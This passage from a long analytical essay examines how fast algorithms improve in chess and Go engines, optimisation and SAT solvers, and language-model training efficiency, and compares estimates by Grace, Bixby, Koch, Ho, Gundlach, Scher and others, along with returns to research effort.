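Elo ratings could therefore rise in a perfectly straight line while progress in software efficiency accelerated sevenfold or eightfold. I wouldn't conclude that this happened, because the 30 is the top of a range that Grace got by subtracting several other rough estimates. But a steady rise in ratings is poor evidence that software efficiency improved at a steady pace.

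Comparing engines on equal hardware removes the need to estimate how much of the improvement came from hardware. The best engine of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006 when both used the same number of processors. If each doubling of compute adds 60 points, software efficiency doubled every 20 months over this period. If it adds 30 points, efficiency doubled every 10 months. Both rates are faster than the long-run estimate of one doubling every 2.4 years, even though the period includes the flat spell.

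Thompson and colleagues attribute much more of the improvement to computing. They fitted a line to 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing goes with 242 more Elo points. Strength therefore rose in a straight line while computing rose exponentially. They found the same broad pattern in weather forecasting, where ten times as much computing goes with three-day forecasts whose error is a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower.

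In chess, differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in playing strength. In the same data, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power by 38% a year. Based on the fitted line, the growth in computing power would account for all but about four points of the annual gain in ratings.

That is probably far too little for software. Programs improved while computers got faster, and the fit has no separate term for the date, so its estimate of computing's effect includes both kinds of progress. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern engine could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation on the grounds that people in these fields had tested whether more computing helped and had spent heavily on it. This is good evidence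 that computing improves play, but it doesn't show how much of the historical rise came from computing.

The straight line found by Thompson and colleagues also doesn't rule out falling returns to speed. They compared different programs, rather than varying the speed of one program as the Belle experiments did, and the later programs may have made better use of fast computers.

### Go before AlphaGo

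Computer Go began with Albert Zobrist's 1970 dissertation, so researchers had been working on it for 46 years when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The estimate that programs improved by about one stone a year comes from several patchy sources. One is the Ing Cup, where the winning program could challenge strong young players with a handicap in its favour. The smallest handicap at which a program could win fell by a little under a stone a year until the contest ended in 2000. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change over another three. Another source is an online Go server, where the program Zen improved by close to one rank a year between 2009 and 2013.

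Between those two series, Go programs gained a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, which was introduced in 2006. Earlier programs struggled because it is difficult to write rules that judge a Go position. Monte Carlo tree search instead estimates a move's value by playing many quick simulated games from the resulting position, and it runs more simulations for moves that have done well. Thompson and colleagues say that this significantly improved performance, and programs reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board.

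The pace in stones was about the same before and after this apparent restart. The older methods may have been nearing their limits, with the new one continuing progress at a similar speed, as in the overlapping S-curves described earlier. The records from the early 2000s are too poor to test this, because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no reliable ratings.

Grace again attributes about half of the progress in Go to hardware, though each further doubling brought a smaller gain in Elo. Thompson and colleagues find almost the same return to computing in Go as in chess, 246 points for a tenfold increase, but computing explains only 49% of the variation among 104 Go programs. Go programs with similar computing therefore differed much more in strength than chess programs did, perhaps because their methods differed more.

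In a 2008 test, a weak program called FatMan needed 1,024 simulated games per move to play about as well as MoGo, a leading program, did with 64. That is a 16-fold difference, or four doublings, between two programs available in the same year, though a simulation may not take the same amount of computing in each. Anyone who measured efficiency gains from FatMan would have counted those doublings as progress, even though both programs already existed.

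### Integer programming and the unused ideas of 1998

Optimisation software has much better data, because people can run old versions on new computers. A linear program is a problem of finding the cheapest plan when all the costs and limits are linear. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers. In the 1960s the UK's National Coal Board used one to choose which mines to close, since each mine had to either close or stay open.

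The standard method, branch and bound, first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the easier linear program. If the answer is to close 2.5 mines, the solver splits the problem into a branch with at most two closures and a branch with at least three, then repeats the process on each. It can drop a branch when the best plan there would cost more than a whole-number plan it has already found.

In 2007 Robert Bixby ran 12 successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 1,892 practical problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) multiplies the speedups between versions and reports a total speedup of more than 29,000 times from 1991 to 2007. Gurobi, a newer solver, was about as fast as the last of those CPLEX versions when it came out in 2009, and was 16.2 times faster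 by 2012. The combined speedup is about 470,000 times.

Hernandez and Brown calculate from these data that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The doubling time was also 13 months between 1991 and 2007, so there was no sign of a slowdown by 2012. This is very fast progress for a field that was already over 25 years old when the series began, as the first commercial mixed-integer codes date from the mid-1960s.

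The largest single gain, more than 10x, came in 1998. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* labels it "Mining Theoretical Backlog" in a chart of solver progress (2023). For some thirty years, researchers had been publishing ideas for solving integer programs, but almost none had reached commercial software. The CPLEX team went through this work systematically and implemented as much as it could. Many of the ideas were cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones, so the solver has fewer branches to explore.

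These ideas were already known, and in the 1980s two groups of researchers had added some of them to commercial solvers and solved practical problems that looked intractable with ordinary branch and bound. The solver companies still didn't change their products. Bixby thinks the success of the 1970s codes led to stagnation, and those codes were also difficult to build on. A tenfold improvement went unused for years, even though the low-hanging-fruit explanation assumes that people make the easy improvements first.

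Hernandez and Brown caution that Bixby was Gurobi's chief executive and had an incentive to show large gains. This was also the fastest algorithmic progress they knew of in a related field over that period, so it is not typical. They think the time limit makes the estimate conservative, because when an old solver would have needed a month, Bixby recorded only 30,000 seconds.

### Why the speedup depends on the averaging

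The way Bixby combined the results has a larger effect. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the geometric mean of the speedups on problems that at least one of the two could solve. Suppose version 1 solves problem A in 10,000 seconds and versions 2 and 3 both take 100. Only version 3 can solve problem B, which takes it 300 seconds. The measured speedup over the whole period is 100x on each problem. But the first step includes only A, so its gain is 100x. The second step includes both problems, with speedups of 1x for A and 100x for B, so its gain is 10x. Multiplying the two steps gives a total of 1,000x.

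The larger figure could still be right, because version 2 may have been much faster than version 1 on problem B but still too slow to finish. Multiplying the steps in effect assumes that solvers sped up at the same rate on unsolved problems as on solved ones, and nobody can check that without letting the old solvers run for years.

Comparing the first and last versions directly avoids this assumption but leaves out progress on problems that the old version was far from solving. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) summarises three earlier comparisons of this kind, all using CPLEX, and adds another, which takes the fastest of several solvers on each problem.

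| Period | Speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | 67.9x | 2.6 years |
| 1997–2002 | 12x | 1.4 years |
| 2002–2012 | 4.7x | 4.5 years |
| 2001–2020 | 50x | 3.5 years |

The first row compares the same two versions of CPLEX as Bixby's 29,000x estimate and uses the same time limit. Changing the method reduces the estimated gain by a factor of more than 400.

Most of the apparent slowdown, from Bixby's doubling time of 13 months to one of 3.5 years since 2001, comes from how the speedup was measured. Koch and colleagues' 50x speedup covers only problems that both old and new solvers could finish within 24 hours. In the newest collection, 149 of 240 problems were beyond all the old solvers, while the new ones typically took 104 seconds.

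Koch and colleagues also report speedups on that collection with unsolved problems counted as taking the full time allowed. The speedup is 37x with a one-hour limit and 335x with a 24-hour limit, which correspond to doubling times of 3.8 and 2.4 years. The 1991–2007 comparison had a limit of about eight hours and gave a doubling time of 2.6 years, between those two figures. When the methods are roughly similar, there is little sign that progress was slower in the two decades after 2001 than in the 1990s and early 2000s.

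There is better evidence of a slowdown after the 1998 jump. In the table, CPLEX improved about three times as fast between 1997 and 2002 as in the following decade. The later figure is too low because the old version ran out of time on a quarter of the problems, but this may not explain the whole difference. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a total speedup of 780,000x between 1991 and 2015, only 1.7 times Bixby's total for 2012. If the two estimates are comparable, speed doubled about every four years between 2012 and 2015. Both results fit the explanation that developers progressed quickly by applying old theory, then slowed once they had used most of it.

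Part of the recent gain also did not come from better algorithms. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one, and developers have tuned their products on the public test problems. Koch and colleagues observe that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems, a clear case of diminishing returns, but they still see significant algorithmic improvements with every release. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (July 2026) likewise described progress as continuing, through many small improvements rather than any single technique.

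### Linear programming's second start

The simplex method, the main algorithm for linear programming, dates from 1947. It works by moving from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. By the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of development, the general view was that computers would get faster but the algorithm wouldn't get much better.

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a practical method that goes through the interior of the region instead. Researchers developed it into a family of fast algorithms, and the competition also revived work on the simplex method. Bixby reports that the best available algorithm became 3,300 times faster on the same hardware between 1988 and 2004, doubling in speed every 16 months. In 1985 the field still had about twenty years of large gains ahead of it, so a forecast that the easy gains were gone would have been wrong.

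Then progress nearly stopped. Bixby found essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms after 2004, and Gurobi repeated in its 2017 slides that there had been little since. Koch and colleagues measured a 9x gain from 2001 to 2020, a doubling time of a little over six years. Some of that gain came from having more algorithms to choose from, since individual algorithms often hadn't got faster.

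Progress may be speeding up again, this time on graphics processors. These chips suit dense calculations, but the problems consist mostly of zeros, so the chips were a poor fit, and in 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. Newer methods rely mainly on multiplying matrices by vectors, which the chips do well. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports a solver of this type that is three to four times as fast as its predecessor at moderate accuracy, and 6.8 times as fast if another program simplifies the problem first. These figures compare one new solver with another, so they don't show how much the best solving time for a typical linear program has fallen. The field has had at least one slow period, one fast one and another slow one, and its age alone would not have predicted any of them.

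### Surges on individual problems

Progress on a single problem usually starts with a surge. In the typical life cycle that Koch and colleagues describe, a problem first goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then steadily reduce the time needed to solve it until it counts as easy, and after that nearly all further gains come from hardware.

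One of their examples is a linear program with 29 million variables that nobody could solve when it became public in 2008. The first solution, in April 2009, took 139 days. About ten years later, solving it took 16.5 hours on a much larger machine, a speedup of about 200x. They call the first year's change, from impossible to possible, "infinite progress".

The same thing happened with Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Grace reproduces historical solution times that João Marques-Silva collected. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold speedup in two years. Over the next five years, the time fell by only another factor of 11. Another problem was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1998 and took 2.9 seconds in 2001.

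Marques-Silva chose these problems to illustrate fast progress, and it isn't clear whether he kept the hardware fixed. But the second problem's surge came several years after the first's, so in each case the ability to solve that problem was new, not the field. If people keep moving on to harder problems, a field can improve steadily overall while progress on each problem fades. Hernandez and Brown partly explain the smooth integer-programming trend this way, since it combines many problems of different difficulty.

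SAT competitions provide a fairer sample, because the organisers choose most of the problems without knowing how quickly solvers will improve on them. Grace compared industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in successive contests. Solution times fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. The first rate would double solving speed in about five years, and the second in about a year and a half. The 2011 computers had more memory but slightly slower processors, and Grace thinks the hardware change was too small to explain the difference.

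The second period also had more hard problems, and progress is faster on hard problems. Times fell by 24% a year for problems that initially took more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that took less than one second. But progress was faster in the second period within each of these groups. Grace points out that if progress is faster on harder problems, it should slow on any given problem as that problem becomes easier. This matches the life cycle Koch and colleagues describe. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend for the whole field, but they go against the idea that a mature field must be slowing down.

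Over a longer period, better software has improved SAT solving about as much as better hardware has. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test in which researchers ran 2019 solvers on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

### A survey of 128 kinds of algorithm

All these fields attracted attention partly because they improved, which makes them a biased sample. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, reduced this bias by taking their cases from 57 textbooks, treating a problem as important if a textbook author chose to discuss it. They found 128 families of algorithms, each giving exact solutions to one problem, and traced their improvements through 1,137 research papers.

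Among these decades-long records, this survey offers the best evidence of a general slowdown. In the 1970s, researchers improved 30% of the algorithm families known at the time. In later decades, they improved a smaller share and discovered fewer new families. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy ideas may have been "fished-out". Another possibility is that researchers turned to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out.

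The definition of an improvement also matters. Sherry and Thompson count a new algorithm only if, in the worst case, its number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem. They would count going from *n*² steps to *n* log *n*, which means about 50,000 times fewer steps for a list of a million items, but not making every step twice as fast. No known method avoids exponential growth on the worst mixed-integer programs, so Bixby's 470,000x speedup would not count.

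Under this definition, many problems also have a hard limit. Once someone has found an algorithm with the slowest possible growth, no later work on that family can count. The share of families improved per decade would then fall as more of them reached their limits. This kind of progress would really be running out, but people could still be making the same algorithms faster in practice.

Even the typical pace depends on the size of the problem. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. The same discoveries therefore give a doubling time of 12 years for the smallest of these inputs and less than three years for the largest. The improvements are large and infrequent, unlike the steady gains in hardware, so a few years of data on one family would usually show either no progress or a very large jump.

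## Language models: statistical estimates over a growing field

Machine translation had a jump of this kind in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Hernandez and Brown compared it with Seq2Seq, a neural translation system from 2014 that took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train fully, and it matched the quality of Seq2Seq's English-to-French translations about a fifth of the way through. Training efficiency had therefore risen 61x in three years, doubling every six months. Compared with GNMT, a stronger system from 2016, the gain was 9x in one year, a doubling every four months.

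Both rates are much faster than in image recognition, and neural translation was a young method. But both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they measure a single invention from two starting points. They also don't show a slowdown. If the two levels of performance were comparable, dividing 61 by 9 would give a 6.8x gain over the first two years. That is a doubling every nine months, and the third year would have been faster. Language modelling has a longer record.

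### A rate fitted to 231 models

Few people retrain old language models to see how much compute they need, so Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the rate of efficiency gains statistically in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published results from 2012 to 2023 and tested 25 models themselves. This gave them 231 models with enough detail to use, each with a measured loss on a standard collection of text.

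They started from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as a model gets larger and trains on more text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that no model can remove. The remaining letters are constants. To include progress, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. A model from year *Y* performs as if it had *N* × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters and *D* × e^(b(Y − Y₀)) tokens, where *Y*₀ is a reference year. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time for efficiency is

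ln 2 ÷ (a + b)

The result was 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round the yearly rate to 3x. Ho later updated the data and, in a post for Epoch AI, gave a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year.

The formula can't show a slowdown, because *a* and *b* are constants. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which the rate could change once, at the start of a chosen year from 2016 to 2020. For every cutoff year, the central estimate of the rate was higher after the change than before. The difference was usually small but was very pronounced for 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced.

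If the easy improvements had been running out, the later rates should have been slower. This comparison is the most direct test of the question for language models, and it provides mild evidence against a slowdown. But the test is weak because there are few data from before 2017, and Ho and colleagues say they had too little statistical power to detect modest changes.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between pairs of models into the parts due to scale and to algorithms. Algorithms accounted for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. This share can fall even when algorithms improve at a constant rate, if compute starts growing faster. For example, if efficiency triples every year while compute doubles, algorithms contribute 61% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute instead grows tenfold a year,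 their share is 32%. Ho and colleagues prefer this explanation because they found no drop in the rate of algorithmic progress after the Transformer in their cutoff test.

They also tried the simpler method of choosing a level of loss and tracking the compute that later models used to reach it. Efficiency doubled every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM and every 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2, both models from 2019. The bands of loss used for these two levels overlap, so the large difference probably comes from which few models happened to fall into each band. At the level of Gopher, a much stronger model from 2021, efficiency doubled every 6.9 months. These results show no sign that the compute needed falls faster for newer levels of loss.

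### What the gains consist of

Ho and colleagues' fit estimates the total gain but doesn't identify the inventions behind it. In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding each token's position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a simple step inside each layer) cut it by a factor of 1.17. Newer learning-rate schedules cut it by a factor of less than 1.05. No single component cut it by as much as a factor of 4.

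The savings also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old components at once, they measured a loss of only 1.33x, compared with the 3.43x expected from testing each one separately. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing parts separately and multiplying the results therefore overstates the total.

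Together, the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than 10x, and they estimate that other inventions in the literature add less than another 10x. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a total gain of about 22,000x.

Most of the missing progress comes from scale, because the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends for the two designs to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they take as the 2025 frontier. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 846.

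A second invention gave a gain of nearly 10x at that size by correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 the standard advice was to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Mistakes in this balance waste more compute as compute budgets grow. On a logarithmic scale, the two inventions account for 91% of the total gain over an LSTM.

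Gundlach and colleagues can explain a gain of 6,930x between 2012 and 2023. They describe this as within a factor of 3.2 of the earlier estimate of 22,000x, but the two figures cover different periods. The earlier estimate covers the nine years from 2014, while their total corresponds to eleven years at 2.23x a year. Doubling every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000x, so the unexplained factor is closer to 13. Better data, which they didn't test, could account for some of it.

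Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the 846x figure from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute at which they apply it. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's advantage from published models at 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x, and their formula gives almost the same advantage at every size. Among earlier experiments, a study of speech models found that Transformers benefit more from scale than LSTMs, while a translation study that included a hybrid of the two designs found little difference. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better settings might help large LSTMs, which few people have tried to tune.

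I'm more confident in the direction of the result than in its size. But if the advantage levelled off soon after the tested range, most of the accounting would no longer hold.

### How one recipe can seem to keep improving

Suppose a laboratory adopts a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) and then invents nothing else. Every year it trains a larger version, using 4.2 times as much compute as the year before. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, while it would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

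Both calculations are correct. The LSTM would need a growing multiple of the laboratory's budget to keep up, while the ordinary Transformer would always need twice that budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this can lead people to mistake one algorithm's growing advantage for a steady supply of new algorithms.

The apparent rate of efficiency gains also depends on how fast compute budgets grow. If the advantage over an LSTM is a power of compute, then 63% growth in that advantage from a 4.2x increase in compute implies an exponent of about 0.34. We can use this exponent to estimate how much the advantage would grow if budgets grew faster or slower.

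| Yearly growth in compute | Apparent gain against an LSTM | Apparent gain against an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2x | 1.63x | none |
| 2x | 1.27x | none |
| none | none | none |

None of these rows includes a new invention. Yet someone using the LSTM as the reference would see fast progress that slows and then stops, and might conclude that researchers had used up the easy ideas. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because progress could continue at a steady 3x a year for some time after researchers ran out of new ideas, as long as budgets kept growing.

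This weakens the evidence from Ho and colleagues' cutoff test. Their models span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute, and the later ones are generally larger. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, some of that growth will appear in their formula as progress over time. They note that spending on compute rose sharply around 2018 and 2019. The slightly faster rates they found after most cutoffs could come from larger training runs rather than more inventions. They also tried versions of the formula in which the benefit of scale changes over the years. These fitted almost as well, so the published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

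Holding performance fixed avoids this problem. For example, the compute AlexNet needed to reach its level of performance never changes, so a better design produces a saving only once. The problem arises when the target rises with the performance of the best models, as it does in most discussions of language models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case where better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Capabilities would then eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. But researchers with a fixed compute budget might start looking for ideas that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The 31x gain in the NanoGPT speedrun suggests there is a fair amount to find.

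### Newer and faster estimates

Ho led another paper in December 2025 that measured capability by benchmark results instead of loss on a fixed text. According to Epoch AI, the paper's main method gives an efficiency gain of 6x a year, and two alternative methods give 10x and 20x. A separate estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is still 3x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Across scores, the compute needed falls by a median of 16x a year. Weighting the scores by his own judgement of how informative they are gives about 60x, which means the compute needed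 halves every two months.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2–40x |
| Ho and others, 2025, main method | 6x | 2–50x |
| Ho and others, 2025, simple regression | 20x | 7–40x |
| Ho and others, 2025, direct comparison | 10x | 2–400x |
| Scher, 2025, forecast for the next year | 20x | 2–200x |

The rise from 3x to 60x in the table is poor evidence that progress is speeding up, and equally poor evidence against an earlier slowdown. The ranges overlap almost completely, and the estimates differ in the years they cover, how they measure capability, and whether they include training done after a model has learned to predict text. Ho's 2024 figure leaves out that later training, while Scher's includes it.

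Scher's lines also rest on few models. They give gains of 16x to 26x a year for index scores of 30, 35 and 40, but 30,000x for a score of 45. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example: GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, the gain would be more than 200 million-fold.

In the comments on the post's LessWrong version, a reader argued that the estimate is too high because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Both would make recent models look more capable than they are, so the compute needed to reach a given level of real ability would seem to fall faster than it does.

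Parker Whitfill raises a more general objection to the fitted models. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, comparing language models from the same year will overstate the effect of compute and underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. The estimated rate will be too high if the best algorithms belong to laboratories with little compute. Ho calls this problem potentially devastating for his own 2024 estimate and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

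Ho's best guess is now that efficiency improves about 10x a year across all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says his guess might be different on another day. Even 10x looks high over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would mean about a million-fold gain in efficiency between two designs that aren't very different.

A comparison on a single test suggests slower gains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this, Ho calculates efficiency gains of 2x to 5x a year.

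### Reasoning training and the quantity it changes

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before it answers. It became prominent in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Ho and Berg estimate that it raised early reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics benchmarks as much as 10 times the training compute would have.

One gain of that size would have a large effect on a short series. Suppose efficiency otherwise improves 3x a year, and reasoning training adds a single 10x gain during a two-year window. The total is 90x, or about 9.5x a year. Over the next two years, without another such invention, the rate would return to 3x a year. A single gain could therefore explain most of the difference between the older and newer estimates, even if the pace of ordinary improvements never changed. This would resemble the restarts in Atari and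 linear programming, where a new method arrived in a well-established field.

Beren Millidge, who used to run an AI research group, gives some support to this account in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up, and thinks algorithms began to contribute more once reinforcement learning worked, which he attributes partly to better data. A model can learn from rewards only if it already solves some of the problems. So the improvement was unavailable at first, and became easy only after other work had prepared for it.

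The new target may matter as much as the new method. Once developers began training for difficult mathematics and coding, their models could improve quickly on tests that earlier models had not been specifically trained for. Retuned Atari agents improved quickly for the same reason when researchers started counting frames. There isn't yet a good way to check whether the pace is slowing, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for this training.

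Reasoning models also use much more compute for each answer, which estimates of training efficiency leave out. Readers of Scher's post disagreed about whether this extra compute should count. Scher replied that a better training method is algorithmic progress, as the Transformer was, but conceded that trading training compute for compute at the time of use might make some comparisons unfair. I think the extra compute should count if the question is how much total compute a capability takes, but Scher's answer is reasonable for training compute alone.

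Developers can also make the opposite trade, so that models get cheaper to run while training gets less efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of using a model of fixed capability falls by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition. Developers can lower them further by training a small model for much longer than would be efficient, or by training it on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Spending 10 to 100 times more on training can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run.

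Distillation also affects estimates of training compute, because people usually count only the small model's own training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT's performance with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Distillation is therefore one way models catch up quickly after a new record.

Once researchers adjust prices for hardware, the rate is again close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three sources roughly agree with this: Ho's 2024 estimate (a halving time of 8 months), a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (6 months), and an analysis of the prices of open models (7½ months). Some of the agreement may be luck, since one source concerns training and another the cost of use.

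Work published since mid-2026 hasn't consistently adopted the faster figures. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports the 6x estimate but uses 3x to calculate overall growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still includes the 8.4-month halving time among the estimates it pools.

### Better data, and how long it can last

An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, gives a much lower rate. For each year from 2019 to 2025, researchers chose one openly published method for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They trained small models on different combinations of these, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

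Over the six years, newer models improved efficiency by 3.7x (1.24x a year) and newer data improved it by 12x (1.51x a year). Using both improved it by about 15x (1.57x a year), less than the 44x that multiplying the separate gains would give. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, improvements measured separately overstate their combined effect.

The researchers give several reasons why 1.57x is so far below 3x. Their runs were too small to benefit from ideas that help at scale, and they left out improvements in tokenisation (how software splits text into tokens) and synthetic data (text written by other models). Their benchmarks also affected the result. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 web text it followed, probably because the tests rewarded ordinary English prose. The experiment can't show whether progress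 slowed between 2019 and 2025, because of reversals like this and because its yearly rates come only from comparing those two years.

It does suggest where a slowdown might come from. Most of the newer collections are selections from the same store of web pages, Common Crawl, and repeatedly filtering a fixed store eventually brings little further gain. Larger models may also benefit less from strict filtering, because they need more text and have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. New sources of text could raise the limit. The researchers say they have no particular reason to think synthetic data will fail, but they didn't test it.

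## Progress measured against research effort

Language models may have become 3x more efficient each year because good ideas stayed easy to find, or because laboratories hired fast enough to make up for new ones becoming harder to find. A slowdown could likewise come from harder ideas or from less research. Suppose a field with *r* = 2 has 100 researchers and has accumulated 500 researcher-years of work. Its efficiency will double in about two years. If 90 of the researchers leave, doubling will take more than 20 years, even though the remaining ideas are no harder to find.

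### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split growth into the number of researchers and the growth each one produces, which they call research productivity. Their best-known case is Moore's law. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the early-1970s workforce would have needed about 36 years for one of the later doublings. Bloom and colleagues also found across industries, products and firms that growth continued because rising effort offset falling research productivity.

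Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a reply to an early version of the paper, objects to the word "harder". By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, with only 25 times as many researchers (the early version's figure). Measured by density added, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive. The objection is fair, but we need to count doublings to tell whether efficiency takes longer to double in an old field.

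The returns were high even when measured in doublings. Density doubled about 20 times over four decades while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so *r* was roughly 5. At that value, each doubling takes only about 15% more work than the one before. So ideas can get harder to find for decades without nearly running out.

Falling research productivity doesn't show why ideas became harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* notes that the easy ideas may be gone, and that researchers may also have more to learn before they can add anything new. The cases aren't a random sample, since Bloom and colleagues only used those where they could match research effort to results. For example, they left out the falling price of light because they couldn't count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it.

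### A model with two kinds of diminishing returns

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a more general version of the law *E* = *K*^*r*. They write the growth rate of efficiency *A* as

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

where *I* is the research effort at a given moment and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra people help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. The returns parameter is *r* = λ/β, and when λ is 1 the equation reduces to efficiency growing as a power of cumulative effort.

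If effort and efficiency have both been growing exponentially for a long time, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This method, which Erdil and colleagues call naive, produced the figure of 5 for chips. It can fail badly in a young field. If the same number of people work on a problem every year, the growth rate of effort is zero, so the division gives an infinite return whatever the true value of *r*. The method therefore tends to exaggerate returns in fields where cumulative effort is still small and growing quickly.

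Whom we count as researchers can also push the estimate the other way. Suppose efficiency doubles three times while the number of specialists in a new field grows from 10 to 80. Effort has also doubled three times, so *r* is 1. But if we count everyone in the wider field the specialists depend on, which grew from 1,000 people to 1,400, *r* is about 6. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice matters most when a field is new, because narrow counts start from a low base.

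They also reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data on productivity in the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014 and got an *r* of about 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But researchers and productivity rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that, for estimating λ and β separately, the 66 yearly changes held only about as much information as three independent ones. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect (*p* = 0.13). If that were true, falling output per researcher wouldn't measure how hard ideas were to find. There may be good reasons to believe that research raises productivity, but they have to come from other evidence.

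### Stockfish's testing log

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent data on software research are rare. Computer chess is an exception. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the public testing network for the chess engine Stockfish, and progress by 255 readings of Stockfish's strength since 2013.

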